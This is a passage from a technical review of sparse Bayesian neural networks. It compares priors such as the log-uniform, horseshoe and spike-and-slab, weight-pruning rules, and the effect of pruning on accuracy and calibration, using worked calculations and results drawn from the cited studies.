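Here $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. The penalty is defined only up to a constant because the prior's density doesn't integrate to 1. Molchanov and colleagues chose the constant so that the penalty approaches zero as $\alpha$ approaches infinity and the weight becomes pure noise.

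Automatic relevance determination, which MacKay and Neal developed in the 1990s, starts from an ordinary Gaussian prior but gives every weight its own prior variance and fits that variance to the data. Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, used it for deep networks. The prior variance that minimises the Gaussian cost is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Putting this back into the Gaussian formula cancels the second term and leaves

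$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the same as the first term of the log-uniform cost.

### One weight under four priors

The table gives the KL penalty, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), for a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1 and each of three means.

| Prior | Mean 0 | Mean 0.5 | Mean 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 14.3 |
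| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 0 | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| Relevance determination | 0 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Log-uniform | 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

For a weight with mean 0.5, the penalty under the wide Gaussian is $\ln 10 - 0.37 = 1.9$ nats, nearly all of it due to the weight's precision. Moving the mean to zero would reduce the penalty by only 0.1 nats, so this prior puts almost no pressure on the weight to go to zero. Under the narrow Gaussian, the same move reduces the penalty by 12.5 nats, but the penalty on a weight of 5 is prohibitively large.

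For a weight with posterior mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, relevance determination fits a prior variance of 0.26, which gives a KL penalty of $\tfrac12\ln 26 = 1.6$ nats. Under the log-uniform prior, the penalty depends only on $\alpha$, the posterior variance divided by the squared mean. Here $\alpha$ is 0.04 and the penalty is 2.2 nats. Both priors give no penalty to a weight with zero mean and penalise large weights only mildly. With the standard deviation fixed, multiplying a large mean by ten adds about 2.3 nats under either prior, however large the mean already is.

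### Why a cost that depends on a ratio empties weights

Under relevance determination and the log-uniform prior, the KL term depends only on the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\mu$, because neither prior has a fixed scale. A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 has the same KL as one with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.001. The KL term therefore doesn't keep $\sigma$ near a fixed width, as it does under a Gaussian prior with fixed variance.

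If a weight's mean drops to zero, its KL cost is zero for any $\sigma$. The noise still harms the fit, so the data term pushes $\sigma$ down with no opposing pressure from the KL term, and the distribution collapses into a spike at zero. Molchanov and colleagues describe the same process in terms of dropout. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the noise would ruin the predictions unless $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both went to zero.

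With relevance determination, the single-weight example has an exact solution. The fitted prior variance is $\hat w^2 - 1/500$ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The table shows the resulting mean.

| Best value for the data | Gaussian, 1 | Gaussian, 0.1 | Relevance determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.417 | 0.496 |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0 |

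The weight becomes exactly zero whenever its best value lies within one standard error (0.045) of zero. Just above that limit, the weight loses more than half its size, and far above it, the weight loses almost nothing. One standard error is a weak test, because the estimate of an irrelevant weight, if its error is Gaussian, still lands more than one standard error from zero 32% of the time, and the weight stays in the network.

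The lack of a scale causes trouble for weights that the data don't constrain at all, such as those from a pixel that is always dark. A Gaussian prior keeps the posteriors of these weights wide. Under relevance determination, once a weight's mean is zero, neither term of the objective determines $\sigma$, so it stays wherever initialisation and training noise left it. Pruning then deletes the weight along with its uncertainty.

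### The improper-posterior objection

The log-uniform prior is improper, meaning its density has infinite total mass. The integral is 6.9 between 0.001 and 1, 13.8 between 0.000001 and 1, and grows without limit as the lower end approaches zero. Improper priors are sometimes harmless, because the data can still produce a proper posterior.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that the log-uniform prior generally gives a neural network a posterior that can't be normalised. The prior has infinite mass near zero. Setting a weight to zero rarely makes the training data impossible, so the likelihood there stays above some positive number and the posterior mass is also infinite. The posterior therefore has no mean or variance for a variational distribution to approximate.

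A natural repair is to cut the prior off at a smallest and a largest size, as Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017) did in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*. They pointed out that computers can store only a limited range of numbers anyway. But Hron and colleagues showed that the exact posterior then depends heavily on the cut-offs. Their example is a model with one weight $w$, which gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w})$, and a single observation of "yes". Putting numbers into their formula for the posterior mean gives the following.

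| Allowed sizes of the weight | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| $10^{-38}$ to 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 72 |
| 0.000001 to 1,000,000 | about 36,000 |

Training doesn't reveal the problem. In the truncated version, when the cut-offs are far from the values in use, the KL cost is approximately

$$\ln\frac{b-a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi e}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the logarithms of the cut-offs and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithm of the noise. The cut-offs add only a constant, so they have no effect on the gradients, although they completely change the posterior that the method is meant to approximate.

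Hron and colleagues showed that the algorithm's KL cost rises steadily with $\mu^2/2\sigma^2$, so it acts as a sensible penalty that favours small means and wide distributions. They interpret the method as penalised maximum likelihood, like the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of coefficients, rather than as a failed algorithm. On this interpretation, $\sigma$ no longer approximates the spread of any posterior, which is a serious problem for uncertainty estimates, and there is no principled reason to keep the KL weight at 1.

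Kharitonov and colleagues responded by using relevance determination. For any fixed prior variances, the prior is Gaussian and the posterior is proper, yet the objective is almost the same as with the log-uniform prior. The two KL terms differ by at most 0.64 nats per weight, and the difference vanishes as a weight becomes pure noise. In their tests, the two methods gave similar errors and compression. On CIFAR-10, the error was 7.75% with relevance determination and 8.08% with the log-uniform prior.

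They also placed a gamma distribution over the fitted precisions (one divided by the variance), which adds two settings that trade accuracy against sparsity. Averaging out the precisions instead of fitting them turns each weight's prior into a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. The log-uniform prior is the limit of this distribution as both settings go to zero.

The reply answers the mathematical objection but weakens the meaning of the prior. A network with a million weights now has a million prior variances, all fitted to the data that the prior is supposed to precede. When a weight goes to zero, so does its fitted prior variance, and the model becomes certain that the weight is zero. In the example above, that certainty follows from an estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.045, which is poor evidence that the weight is exactly zero. On the CIFAR-10 network,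 Kharitonov and colleagues also multiplied the KL term by 0.05 to prevent underfitting, so the result isn't the posterior under either prior.

### Removing whole units

All the priors so far act on individual weights. A network with 95% of its weights at zero takes less storage but may run no faster, because most software can't use scattered zeros efficiently, as Neklyudov and colleagues point out. Removing a whole unit, or a whole filter in an image network, makes the layer smaller. To do this, the prior has to give the weights leading into a unit a shared scale, so that they shrink together.

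Sharing one prior variance across a unit's incoming weights changes which connections are worth keeping. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights, all with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. One has a posterior mean of 0.5 and the rest have a mean of zero. With a prior variance fitted to each weight, the KL divergence for the unit is 1.6 nats. With one variance fitted to all 100 weights, that variance is 0.0125 and the KL divergence is $50\ln 1.25 = 11.2$ nats. If all 100 weights had a mean of 0.5, it would be 163 nats under either scheme. A unit-level prior therefore penalises a unit that relies on a single connection more than a weight-level prior does, even if that connection is useful.

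Neklyudov and colleagues multiply each unit's output by a random factor and put their truncated log-uniform prior on the factor. Units whose factor is mostly noise can go. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez use the horseshoe prior instead:

$$w_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau_k^2 v^2 I), \qquad \tau_k \sim C^+(0, b_0), \qquad v \sim C^+(0, b_g)$$

Here $w_k$ holds all the weights into unit $k$, $\tau_k$ is that unit's scale, and $v$ is a scale for the whole layer. $C^+(0,b)$ is the half-Cauchy distribution, with density $2/[\pi b(1 + a^2/b^2)]$ for $a > 0$. This distribution has a lot of mass near zero and a very long tail. The layer scale pulls every unit towards zero, and the long tail lets a few units keep large weights.

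The KL term has no simple formula in terms of the weights alone, so training also learns distributions for the scales. Each weight is the product $w = \tau_k v \beta$, where $\beta$ has a standard Gaussian prior, and the KL term is the sum of the KL divergences for $\beta$, $\tau_k$ and $v$. Ghosh and Doshi-Velez found that this form works much better than approximating $w$ and the scales directly. The weights and their scales depend strongly on each other in the posterior, and a variational family that assumes they are independent can miss this and lose the sparsity.

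For $\tau_k$, with $t = \ln(\tau_k/b_0)$ and a Gaussian of standard deviation $s$ over $t$, the cost works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln(\pi\cosh t)] - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e s^2)$$

Far below $b_0$, this rises by 1 nat for each unit that $t$ falls, which is why the horseshoe shrinks useless units without quite removing them. Suppose a useless unit has 100 incoming weights, each with the curvature of the example weight, and the layer scale is held at 1. Each halving of $\tau_k$ adds 0.7 nats to the KL term, but the improvement in fit from reducing the noise is only a quarter of what the previous halving gave. The two effects balance at $\tau_k = 1/\sqrt{500 \times 100} = 0.0045$.

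### The confidence-weighted horseshoe

*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Mouallem Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) multiplies the KL cost of the unit scales $\tau_k$ by $10^{-9}$ and leaves the other KL costs unchanged. The factor, called a confidence, represents the researcher's trust in that part of the prior. In the example of the useless unit, the factor moves the balance point from 0.0045 to about 0.00000014.

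A factor this small effectively removes the half-Cauchy prior on $\tau_k$, so the scales become fitted numbers, much like the prior variances in relevance determination but with one scale per unit. Mouallem Rosa and colleagues themselves show that such a factor on a prior's settings turns full Bayesian inference into fitting those settings to the data. The name "horseshoe" is therefore a little misleading, and the earlier concern about certainty that a weight is zero also applies here.

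Their linear-regression tests show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They simulated 405 observations of 400 candidate inputs and varied how many inputs affected the output. The table gives each method's error on new data and the share of irrelevant coefficients it put below 0.001.

| Inputs that matter | Horseshoe error | Weighted error | Horseshoe, near zero | Weighted, near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
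| 10 | 1.02 | 1.18 | 22% | 84% |
| 50 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 6% | 85% |
| 100 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3% | 86% |
| 200 | 2.37 | 1.60 | 1% | 88% |

The weighted version was far sparser throughout, but it predicted worse than the plain horseshoe when few inputs mattered, the case sparse priors are meant for. About 15% of the irrelevant coefficients stayed well away from zero. This is consistent with the weak test in relevance determination, where noise alone keeps some irrelevant weights.

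### Spike-and-slab priors

The spike-and-slab prior gives every weight an explicit on-off switch:

$$p(w) = \lambda\,\mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \sigma_0^2) + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_0(w)$$

Here $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on exactly zero (the spike), the Gaussian is the slab, and $\lambda$ is the prior probability that a weight is on. The variational distribution has the same form, with a learned probability $\phi$ that the weight is on and a learned mean and standard deviation for when it is. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the KL cost per weight, which written out is

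$$\phi\ln\frac{\phi}{\lambda} + (1-\phi)\ln\frac{1-\phi}{1-\lambda} + \phi\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl[\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_0^2)\bigr]$$

When a weight is certainly on, its switch adds $\ln(1/\lambda)$ to the usual Gaussian KL penalty, whatever the weight's size.

Bai and colleagues set the charge with a formula based on the number of weights $T$, the number of hidden layers $L$, their width $N$, the number of inputs $p$ and the number of examples $n$. For their digit classifier, which has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights, the charge is about 16 nats, equivalent to a prior probability of roughly one in ten million that any given weight is on. With that charge, the example weight stays only if its best value is at least 0.28 from zero, which is more than six standard errors, whereas relevance determination requires only one standard error. Even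 so, the trained classifier kept about 5% of its weights, so the data outweighed a prior under which the expected number of active weights was below one.

A switch is either on or off, so backpropagation can't adjust it smoothly. Bai and colleagues use the hard switch when computing predictions and a smooth approximation, a number between 0 and 1, when computing gradients.

Hubin and Storvik (2024), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian slab with a Student's t distribution, which penalizes large weights less, and fitted the prior's settings to the data. They also allowed the switches within a layer to be correlated, because one weight's usefulness can depend on which others are on.

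### The convergence guarantee

*Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning* (2019) proved that sparse variational approximations with spike-and-slab priors learn smooth functions at close to the best possible rate as data accumulate. However, its theory assumed a fixed number of active weights, and it did not provide a practical algorithm. Bai and colleagues later proved a similar result without fixing that number, and supplied an algorithm.

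Their theorem covers regression. It assumes the following:

- The inputs are spread uniformly over a cube, and the outputs are a fixed unknown function plus Gaussian noise of known size.
- All hidden layers have the same width, and the activation function never changes faster than its input, as is true of the usual choices.
- The total number of weights grows without limit as data accumulate.
- The slab's variance is constant and $\lambda$ follows their formula.
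- The best number of active weights, $s^*$, grows slowly enough compared with the number of examples, and at $s^*$ the error from using a sparse network is of the same order as the error from the variational approximation.

Under these conditions, networks drawn from the best variational distribution approach the true function. With high probability, their average squared distance from it is at most

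$$C\,r_n \ln^{2\delta} n + C'(r_n + \xi_n), \qquad r_n = \frac{s^*}{n}\left[(L+1)\ln N + \ln\!\left(p\sqrt{n/s^*}\right)\right]$$

The distance is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is defined here so that its square can't exceed 1. $\xi_n$ is the error of the best sparse network, $\delta$ is any number above 1, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $C'$ may be any sequence that grows without limit.

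The bound gives no information at realistic sizes. With 60,000 examples, 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 1,000 active weights, $r_n$ is about 0.46 and $\ln^2 n$ is 121. If $C = 1$, the first term alone is above 55, but the quantity being bounded can't exceed 1. Bai and colleagues say that their choice of $\lambda$ is justified only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and Hubin and Storvik question how relevant such limits are when a network has more weights than examples.

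The theorem also concerns the best possible variational distribution, which gradient descent may not find. The smooth approximation to the switches adds an error that the proof doesn't cover. Bai and colleagues conjecture, based on a check with simple models, that this error is harmless. The theorem doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data, or whether the network turns off the right weights.

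Their simulations are more informative about practice. In one, they generated 500 training examples from a small sparse network with 100 inputs, most of them irrelevant, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then trained a network under each prior and checked how often its 95% prediction intervals contained the truth.

| Prior | Error on new data | Coverage of 95% intervals | Weights kept |
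|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.53 | 90.7% | 100% |
| Log-uniform | 1.07 | 75.5% | 20.8% |
| Horseshoe | 1.29 | 67.0% | 32.1% |
| Spike-and-slab | 1.00 | 96.4% | 2.2% |

The spike-and-slab network reached the lowest possible error and selected exactly the right inputs, in a test that suited it because the true model was sparse. When Bai and colleagues generated data from a small dense network instead, all four priors gave nearly the same error, but the spike-and-slab intervals still covered 97.5% of cases, against 76.4% for the log-uniform prior and 83.5% for the horseshoe. The log-uniform intervals were too narrow in both tests, as expected if that prior's standard deviations don't approximate a posterior. In a third test, with five relevant inputs out of 200, the spike-and-slab prior again gave the lowest error but missed 16% of the relevant inputs, probably because of its high penalty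 per weight.

### Gaussian, horseshoe and weighted horseshoe in 2026

Mouallem Rosa and colleagues compared three unit-level treatments: a Gaussian prior, the horseshoe and the confidence-weighted horseshoe. They first fitted networks with two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 400 units to 300 noisy points along a sine wave. The table gives the share of weights with an average size below 0.00001 across the three widths.

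| Prior | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0–0.1% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Horseshoe | 0.4–1.0% | 23.5–96.2% |
| Weighted horseshoe | 97.0–99.3% | 98.0–99.7% |

All three networks overestimated the noise, which had a true standard deviation of 0.2, but the Gaussian network was the worst at separating it from the signal. Its estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.72 as the layers grew, while the weighted horseshoe's stayed at 0.29 and the plain horseshoe's at about 0.31.

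On MNIST digits, the two horseshoe networks were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the Gaussian one. The weighted version ended up at a similar size whatever its starting width. With 50 to 1,600 units per layer at the start, it finished with 26 to 36 active units in the first layer and 15 to 32 in the second, and its accuracy was always between 97.6% and 97.9%.

*SoU-RHS* (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel, 2026) tested networks with six convolutional layers on harder images. It put a shared scale on each filter and added a cap that stops the largest filters from growing without limit. The table shows results for networks that started with 512 filters per layer, or 3,072 in total. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

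| Dataset | Ordinary network | Gaussian prior | Weighted horseshoe | Filters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.5% / 0.035 | 92.6% / 0.019 | 95.0% / 0.009 | 118 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% / 0.080 | 78.5% / 0.038 | 87.3% / 0.020 | 209 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.1% / 0.242 | 41.8% / 0.077 | 63.1% / 0.067 | 430 |
| TinyImageNet | 49.6% / 0.384 | 24.3% / 0.058 | 41.0% / 0.059 | 594 |

The weighted horseshoe had a better negative log-likelihood than both alternatives on all four datasets, while using 4% to 19% of the filters. It was less accurate than the ordinary network at this width, by half a point on SVHN and nearly nine points on TinyImageNet. With 128 filters per layer, it was more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

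The ordinary networks are a weak baseline for calibration because Mouallem Rosa and Arbel trained them without data augmentation and didn't apply temperature scaling. They trained the Bayesian networks for 4,000 passes through the data, with a KL weight of at most 0.5, and the ordinary ones for 500.

The plain horseshoe nearly matched the weighted version's accuracy but kept far more filters. Under the same pruning rule, it kept 2,607 filters on CIFAR-100 with 62.9% accuracy, while the weighted version kept 430 with 63.1%. On CIFAR-10, the plain version kept 2,643 filters with 86.9% accuracy, and the weighted version kept 209 with 87.3%. The extra sparsity therefore comes from the factor of $10^{-9}$, not the horseshoe's shape.

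The Gaussian prior's poor accuracy is due in large part to surplus filters. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 41.8% as the starting width rose from 128 to 512 filters per layer, while the weighted horseshoe's rose slightly. Mouallem Rosa and Arbel then took the small architecture the weighted horseshoe had found and trained a Gaussian-prior network on it from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 53.5%, still about eight points below a weighted horseshoe network retrained in the same way. An ordinary network's accuracy instead fell, from 67.1% at full width to 52.3% on the small architecture.

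## Choosing which weights to remove, and testing again

Most of the priors in the previous section bring weights close to zero but not exactly to zero, so the user still has to choose which weights to delete and then test the smaller network. Deleting a weight from a variational network means setting both its mean and its standard deviation to zero. This also removes the noise that the weight added, so the test has to cover the uncertainty estimates as well as the accuracy.

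### Five removal rules

Five rules are in common use. For weights with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, a researcher can delete:

- the weights with the smallest $|\mu|$, as in the pruning of ordinary networks;
- the weights with the smallest signal-to-noise ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$;
- every weight with $\ln\alpha > 3$, where $\alpha = \sigma^2/\mu^2$;
- every weight whose posterior inclusion probability, meaning the probability that its spike-and-slab switch is on, is below a cut-off such as 50%;
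- every weight whose 95% credible interval, $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$, contains zero.

The rules that use the signal-to-noise ratio, $\alpha$ and the credible interval are the same test with different cut-offs. Since $\alpha$ is one over the square of the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2} > 3 \iff \frac{|\mu|}{\sigma} < e^{-3/2} \approx 0.22$$

and the credible interval contains zero when the ratio is below 1.96. Molchanov and colleagues used the value 3 because it corresponds to a dropout rate, $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, of just over 95%. Their logarithm is the natural one. With a base-10 logarithm, the same 3 would mean a ratio below 0.03.

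The rules can disagree completely. The table compares them on a large but uncertain weight and a small but precise one. An inclusion probability depends on more than $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the last two rows assume that $\mu$ is the value that best fits the data, $\sigma$ is its standard error, and the slab has a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | Mean 0.05, standard deviation 0.01 |
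|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the mean | 0.5, goes second | 0.05, goes first |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1, goes first | 5, goes second |
| $\ln\alpha$ above 3 | 0, stays | −3.2, stays |
| 95% interval contains zero | −0.48 to 1.48, goes | 0.03 to 0.07, stays |
| Inclusion probability, prior 50% | 40%, goes | 99.96%, stays |
| Inclusion probability, prior one in ten million | near 0, goes | 0.03%, goes |

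The last row uses roughly the prior that Bai and colleagues' formula gave for their digit classifier. Under that prior, even a weight five standard errors from zero is removed.

A short calculation shows which order does less damage. If a weight sits near its best value and the other weights stay fixed, setting it to zero raises the training loss, summed over all $N$ examples, by about $\tfrac12 N h \mu^2$, where $h$ is the loss's curvature. Training with a weak prior gives $\sigma^2 \approx 1/(Nh)$, so the rise is about

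$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

This is 0.5 nats for the large, uncertain weight and 12.5 nats for the small, precise one. At the $\ln\alpha = 3$ cut-off it is only 0.025 nats. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the better predictor of damage, provided $\sigma$ is accurate. The calculation ignores retraining, which might let other weights compensate for the deleted one.

### The prior behind each rule

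The $\ln\alpha$ cut-off suits the log-uniform prior and relevance determination because both drive $\alpha$ towards infinity for useless weights, so a high cut-off removes them. It works badly with a plain Gaussian prior, where the mean of an irrelevant weight scatters around zero by about one standard deviation. Only 18% of such weights have means within 0.22 standard deviations of zero, so the cut-off would keep the other 82%.

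The credible-interval rule would identify 95% of irrelevant weights under a wide Gaussian prior. But it requires $\sigma$ to be the standard deviation of a real posterior, so it is a reasonable choice with a Gaussian or horseshoe prior at full KL weight. It is a poor choice with the log-uniform prior, under which a neural network generally has no proper posterior, as Hron and colleagues proved.

Ranking by magnitude implicitly assumes that all weights are on the same scale, as does a Gaussian prior with one width for every weight. Under that prior, the part of the KL divergence that depends on the mean is $\mu^2/2\sigma_p^2$, so the smallest means add the least to it. Ranking by signal-to-noise ratio needs no particular prior because the user chooses the share of weights to delete, but the user must also find out how large that share can be.

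Inclusion probabilities exist only under a spike-and-slab prior, and the usual variational version learns one for each weight. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, instead sample from the posterior with a process that holds weights at exactly zero for part of the time. The share of samples in which a weight is not zero estimates its inclusion probability without a Gaussian approximation.

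Mouallem Rosa and colleagues use a fixed cut-off of 0.00001, which works only with a prior that shrinks weights almost to zero. Neither weight in the table would come close to that cut-off.

The effect of a signal-to-noise cut-off also depends on the KL weight. A network weight with a mean of 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.045 has a ratio of 0.2. Lowering the KL weight to 0.1 reduces the standard deviation to 0.014 and raises the ratio to 0.64, so a cut-off between these two ratios would remove the weight in the first case and keep it in the second. A cut-off from one paper therefore doesn't carry over to a network with a different KL weight. Ranking weights by their ratios is less sensitive to the KL weight, since lowering it shrinks the standard deviations of all the well-constrained weights by about the same factor.

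### Compression results from 2015 to 2019

The best-known results are from small networks. When Blundell and colleagues pruned their digit classifier by signal-to-noise ratio, without retraining, its test error stayed at 1.24% with 75% of the weights deleted. With 98% deleted, leaving 48,000 weights, the error rose to 1.39%, or 15 more mistakes on 10,000 digits. A histogram of the ratios had two peaks, and the 75% mark fell between them, so this network had a natural place to cut. Blundell and colleagues reported only the error rate after pruning, so the experiment doesn't show how pruning affected the uncertainty.

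Two years later, Molchanov and colleagues deleted far more, using the log-uniform prior and the $\ln\alpha$ cut-off.

| Network and data | Error before | Error after | Reduction in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, digits | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68-fold |
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280-fold |
| VGG-style network, CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48-fold |

The LeNets are small digit classifiers, and a 280-fold reduction leaves about 0.4% of the weights. None of the networks needed retraining after pruning, as the 0.025-nat estimate would suggest. Training the VGG-style network from random starting weights failed because too many weights were pruned before they had learned anything. Molchanov and colleagues instead started it from a fully trained ordinary network. Their other remedy was to raise the KL weight gradually from 0 to 1.

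In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) tested whether such methods beat plain magnitude pruning on large tasks. They ran more than 4,000 experiments on a Transformer that translated English into German and a 50-layer image classifier (ResNet-50) trained on ImageNet. Their magnitude pruning gradually deleted the smallest weights during training and let deleted weights return.

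On translation, variational dropout (the method of Molchanov and colleagues) did slightly better at low and medium sparsity, but magnitude pruning was better at 80% sparsity and above. On ImageNet, variational dropout matched or beat magnitude pruning, and it kept accuracy above 70% with less than 4% of the weights, compared with 76.7% for the full network. Gale and colleagues then modified magnitude pruning by leaving the first layer unpruned, removing only 80% of the last layer's weights, and training for 1.5 times as long. This version beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities, and reached 76.5% accuracy at 80% sparsity.

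Magnitude pruning also needed fewer computing resources. On ResNet-50, variational dropout needed more than twice the memory and took 9.75 hours on 32 accelerators, or 312 accelerator-hours. Magnitude pruning took 12.5 hours on 8 accelerators, or 100 accelerator-hours.

The advantage of variational dropout at extreme sparsity seems to come from how it distributes the removed weights across layers. It kept more weights in the first and last layers, which are small but important. The first version of magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of weights from every layer, which left the first layer of ResNet-50 with 188 weights at 98% sparsity.

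Gale and colleagues also found that a cut-off of 3 was not always best. On LeNet-300-100, lowering it from 3 to 2 raised the sparsity from 97.5% to 98.5% and barely changed the accuracy (98.42% to 98.40%). For ResNet-50 they settled on 0.5, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.78, though the choice made little difference. The starting standard deviation mattered much more. With 0.0067 the network couldn't match the accuracy of an ordinary one, with 0.000045 it was accurate but not sparse, and 0.00055 worked.

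So by 2019 there was little reason to choose a variational method for compression alone. Any argument for using one has to be based on its uncertainty estimates, which Gale and colleagues did not measure.

### The Bayesian lottery-ticket study

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns ordinary networks, is that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. Finding the ticket takes many rounds of training the network, deleting the lowest-scoring weights and resetting the remaining weights to their starting values.

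*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* applies this procedure to variational networks on CIFAR-10. It tests two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, and ViT-tiny, a small transformer for images. Every weight has a mean-field Gaussian, and training draws ten sets of weights per minibatch. The KL term is multiplied by 0.1 to prevent the posterior from collapsing. Each round trains for 160 passes through the data, then deletes 20% of the remaining weights in all layers but the last. After 20 rounds, $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of the weights in those layers are left.

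They compared three scores for choosing which weights to delete: the signal-to-noise ratio, the magnitude of the mean, and $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$. The last score favors keeping weights with wide distributions. For example, a weight that is pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, scores 0.1, about twice the score of a precise weight with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01.

| Network | Signal-to-noise ratio and mean magnitude | $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$ |
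|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | slow decline as sparsity rises | drops quickly above 98% sparsity |
| VGG11 | as good as the full network up to 90% sparsity | no visible difference |
| ViT-tiny | improve up to 50% sparsity, decline above 90% | steady, steep decline |

The mean alone was nearly sufficient, and the team concluded that pruning should rely mainly on the mean's magnitude and only secondarily on the standard deviation. This seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which the standard deviation determines the damage. One possible reason is that the standard deviations carried little information in this set-up. They all started at 1% of the usual scale of a layer's starting weights, and the low KL weight keeps them small. If they stay similar within a layer, ranking by $|\mu|/\sigma$ or $|\mu|$ gives nearly the same order. The team didn't test this explanation, and a network at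 full KL weight could behave differently.

The properties a winning ticket needs depend on the architecture. The team tried giving the surviving weights new random starting values and, separately, shuffling which weights survived. For ResNet-18 and VGG11, a network with the right fraction of weights removed from each layer performed nearly as well as the winning ticket, even with new starting values or with the survivors shuffled within each layer. Shuffling across layers, or pruning all layers equally, removed the advantage. ViT-tiny needed both the original starting values and the original pattern of surviving weights. In all three networks, the later layers lost the most weights, and this tendency was stronger than in ordinary networks.

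The team measured calibration with the mean absolute calibration error, a variant of the ECE that weights all confidence bins equally, however few predictions they contain. The error fell at high sparsity for ResNet-18 and ViT-tiny but stayed flat for VGG11. The choice of pruning score made little difference, except that the error dropped most for ViT-tiny under $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, where accuracy also collapsed. A lower calibration error means little when accuracy also falls, and the team reported neither the negative log-likelihood nor the Brier score.

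The team also recorded the best test accuracy reached during each run, which slightly overstates every network's accuracy. Their error bars come from repeatedly sampling the weights of one trained network, so they don't show how much the results would differ in a second training run.

The study's most practical result is a faster way to obtain a sparse variational network. The team found tickets with ordinary networks, copied the surviving weights into the means of a variational network, and trained that network once. With this method, ResNet-18 and VGG11 came close to the accuracy of fully Bayesian tickets, with similar calibration, but ViT-tiny fell short. One training run of VGG11 took 72 minutes with variational inference and 13 without, so 20 variational rounds take 24 hours, compared with about 5.5 hours for 20 ordinary rounds plus one variational run.

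It's unclear whether any of this holds on larger tasks. Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the original, non-Bayesian result with ResNet-50 on ImageNet or with their translation model. In their experiments, sparse networks trained from scratch always did worse than networks pruned during training. The Bayesian study covers only CIFAR-10, although larger versions of the three architectures gave similar curves.

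### What pruning did to the uncertainty estimates

Mohan and Scaife (2021), in *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification*, and Mohan, Scaife and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, measured a radio galaxy classifier's calibration before and after pruning. The two papers report the same experiment at different lengths. The classifier was a small convolutional network trained with Bayes by Backprop on the 584 galaxy images from the IVON comparison described earlier, using a Laplace prior (which has a sharper peak at zero than a Gaussian) and a KL weight of 0.01. At full KL weight, accuracy stayed at around 55%.

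They pruned only the fully connected layers, which hold about 85% of the weights, because each convolutional weight acts at many places in the image. Ranking by signal-to-noise ratio let them delete 30% of the fully connected weights without a significant change in error. They could delete 60% when they chose half of the deletions by smallest magnitude and half by smallest Fisher information, which is roughly each weight's average squared gradient and which Adam already stores.

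The table gives the class-wise uncertainty calibration error, which measures how well an uncertainty score matches the actual rate of mistakes within each class.

| Network | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 9.69% | 16.37% | 10.84% |
| 30% deleted by signal-to-noise ratio | 14.35% | 16.82% | 13.93% |
| 60% deleted by magnitude and Fisher information | 13.43% | 15.29% | 11.25% |

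Both kinds of pruning worsened the calibration of the total uncertainty, while the error rate looked unchanged. The method that removed twice as many weights worsened it less. Each method also seemed to worsen the calibration of the epistemic uncertainty for one of the two galaxy types and improve it for the other, and averaging over the two types hides this difference.

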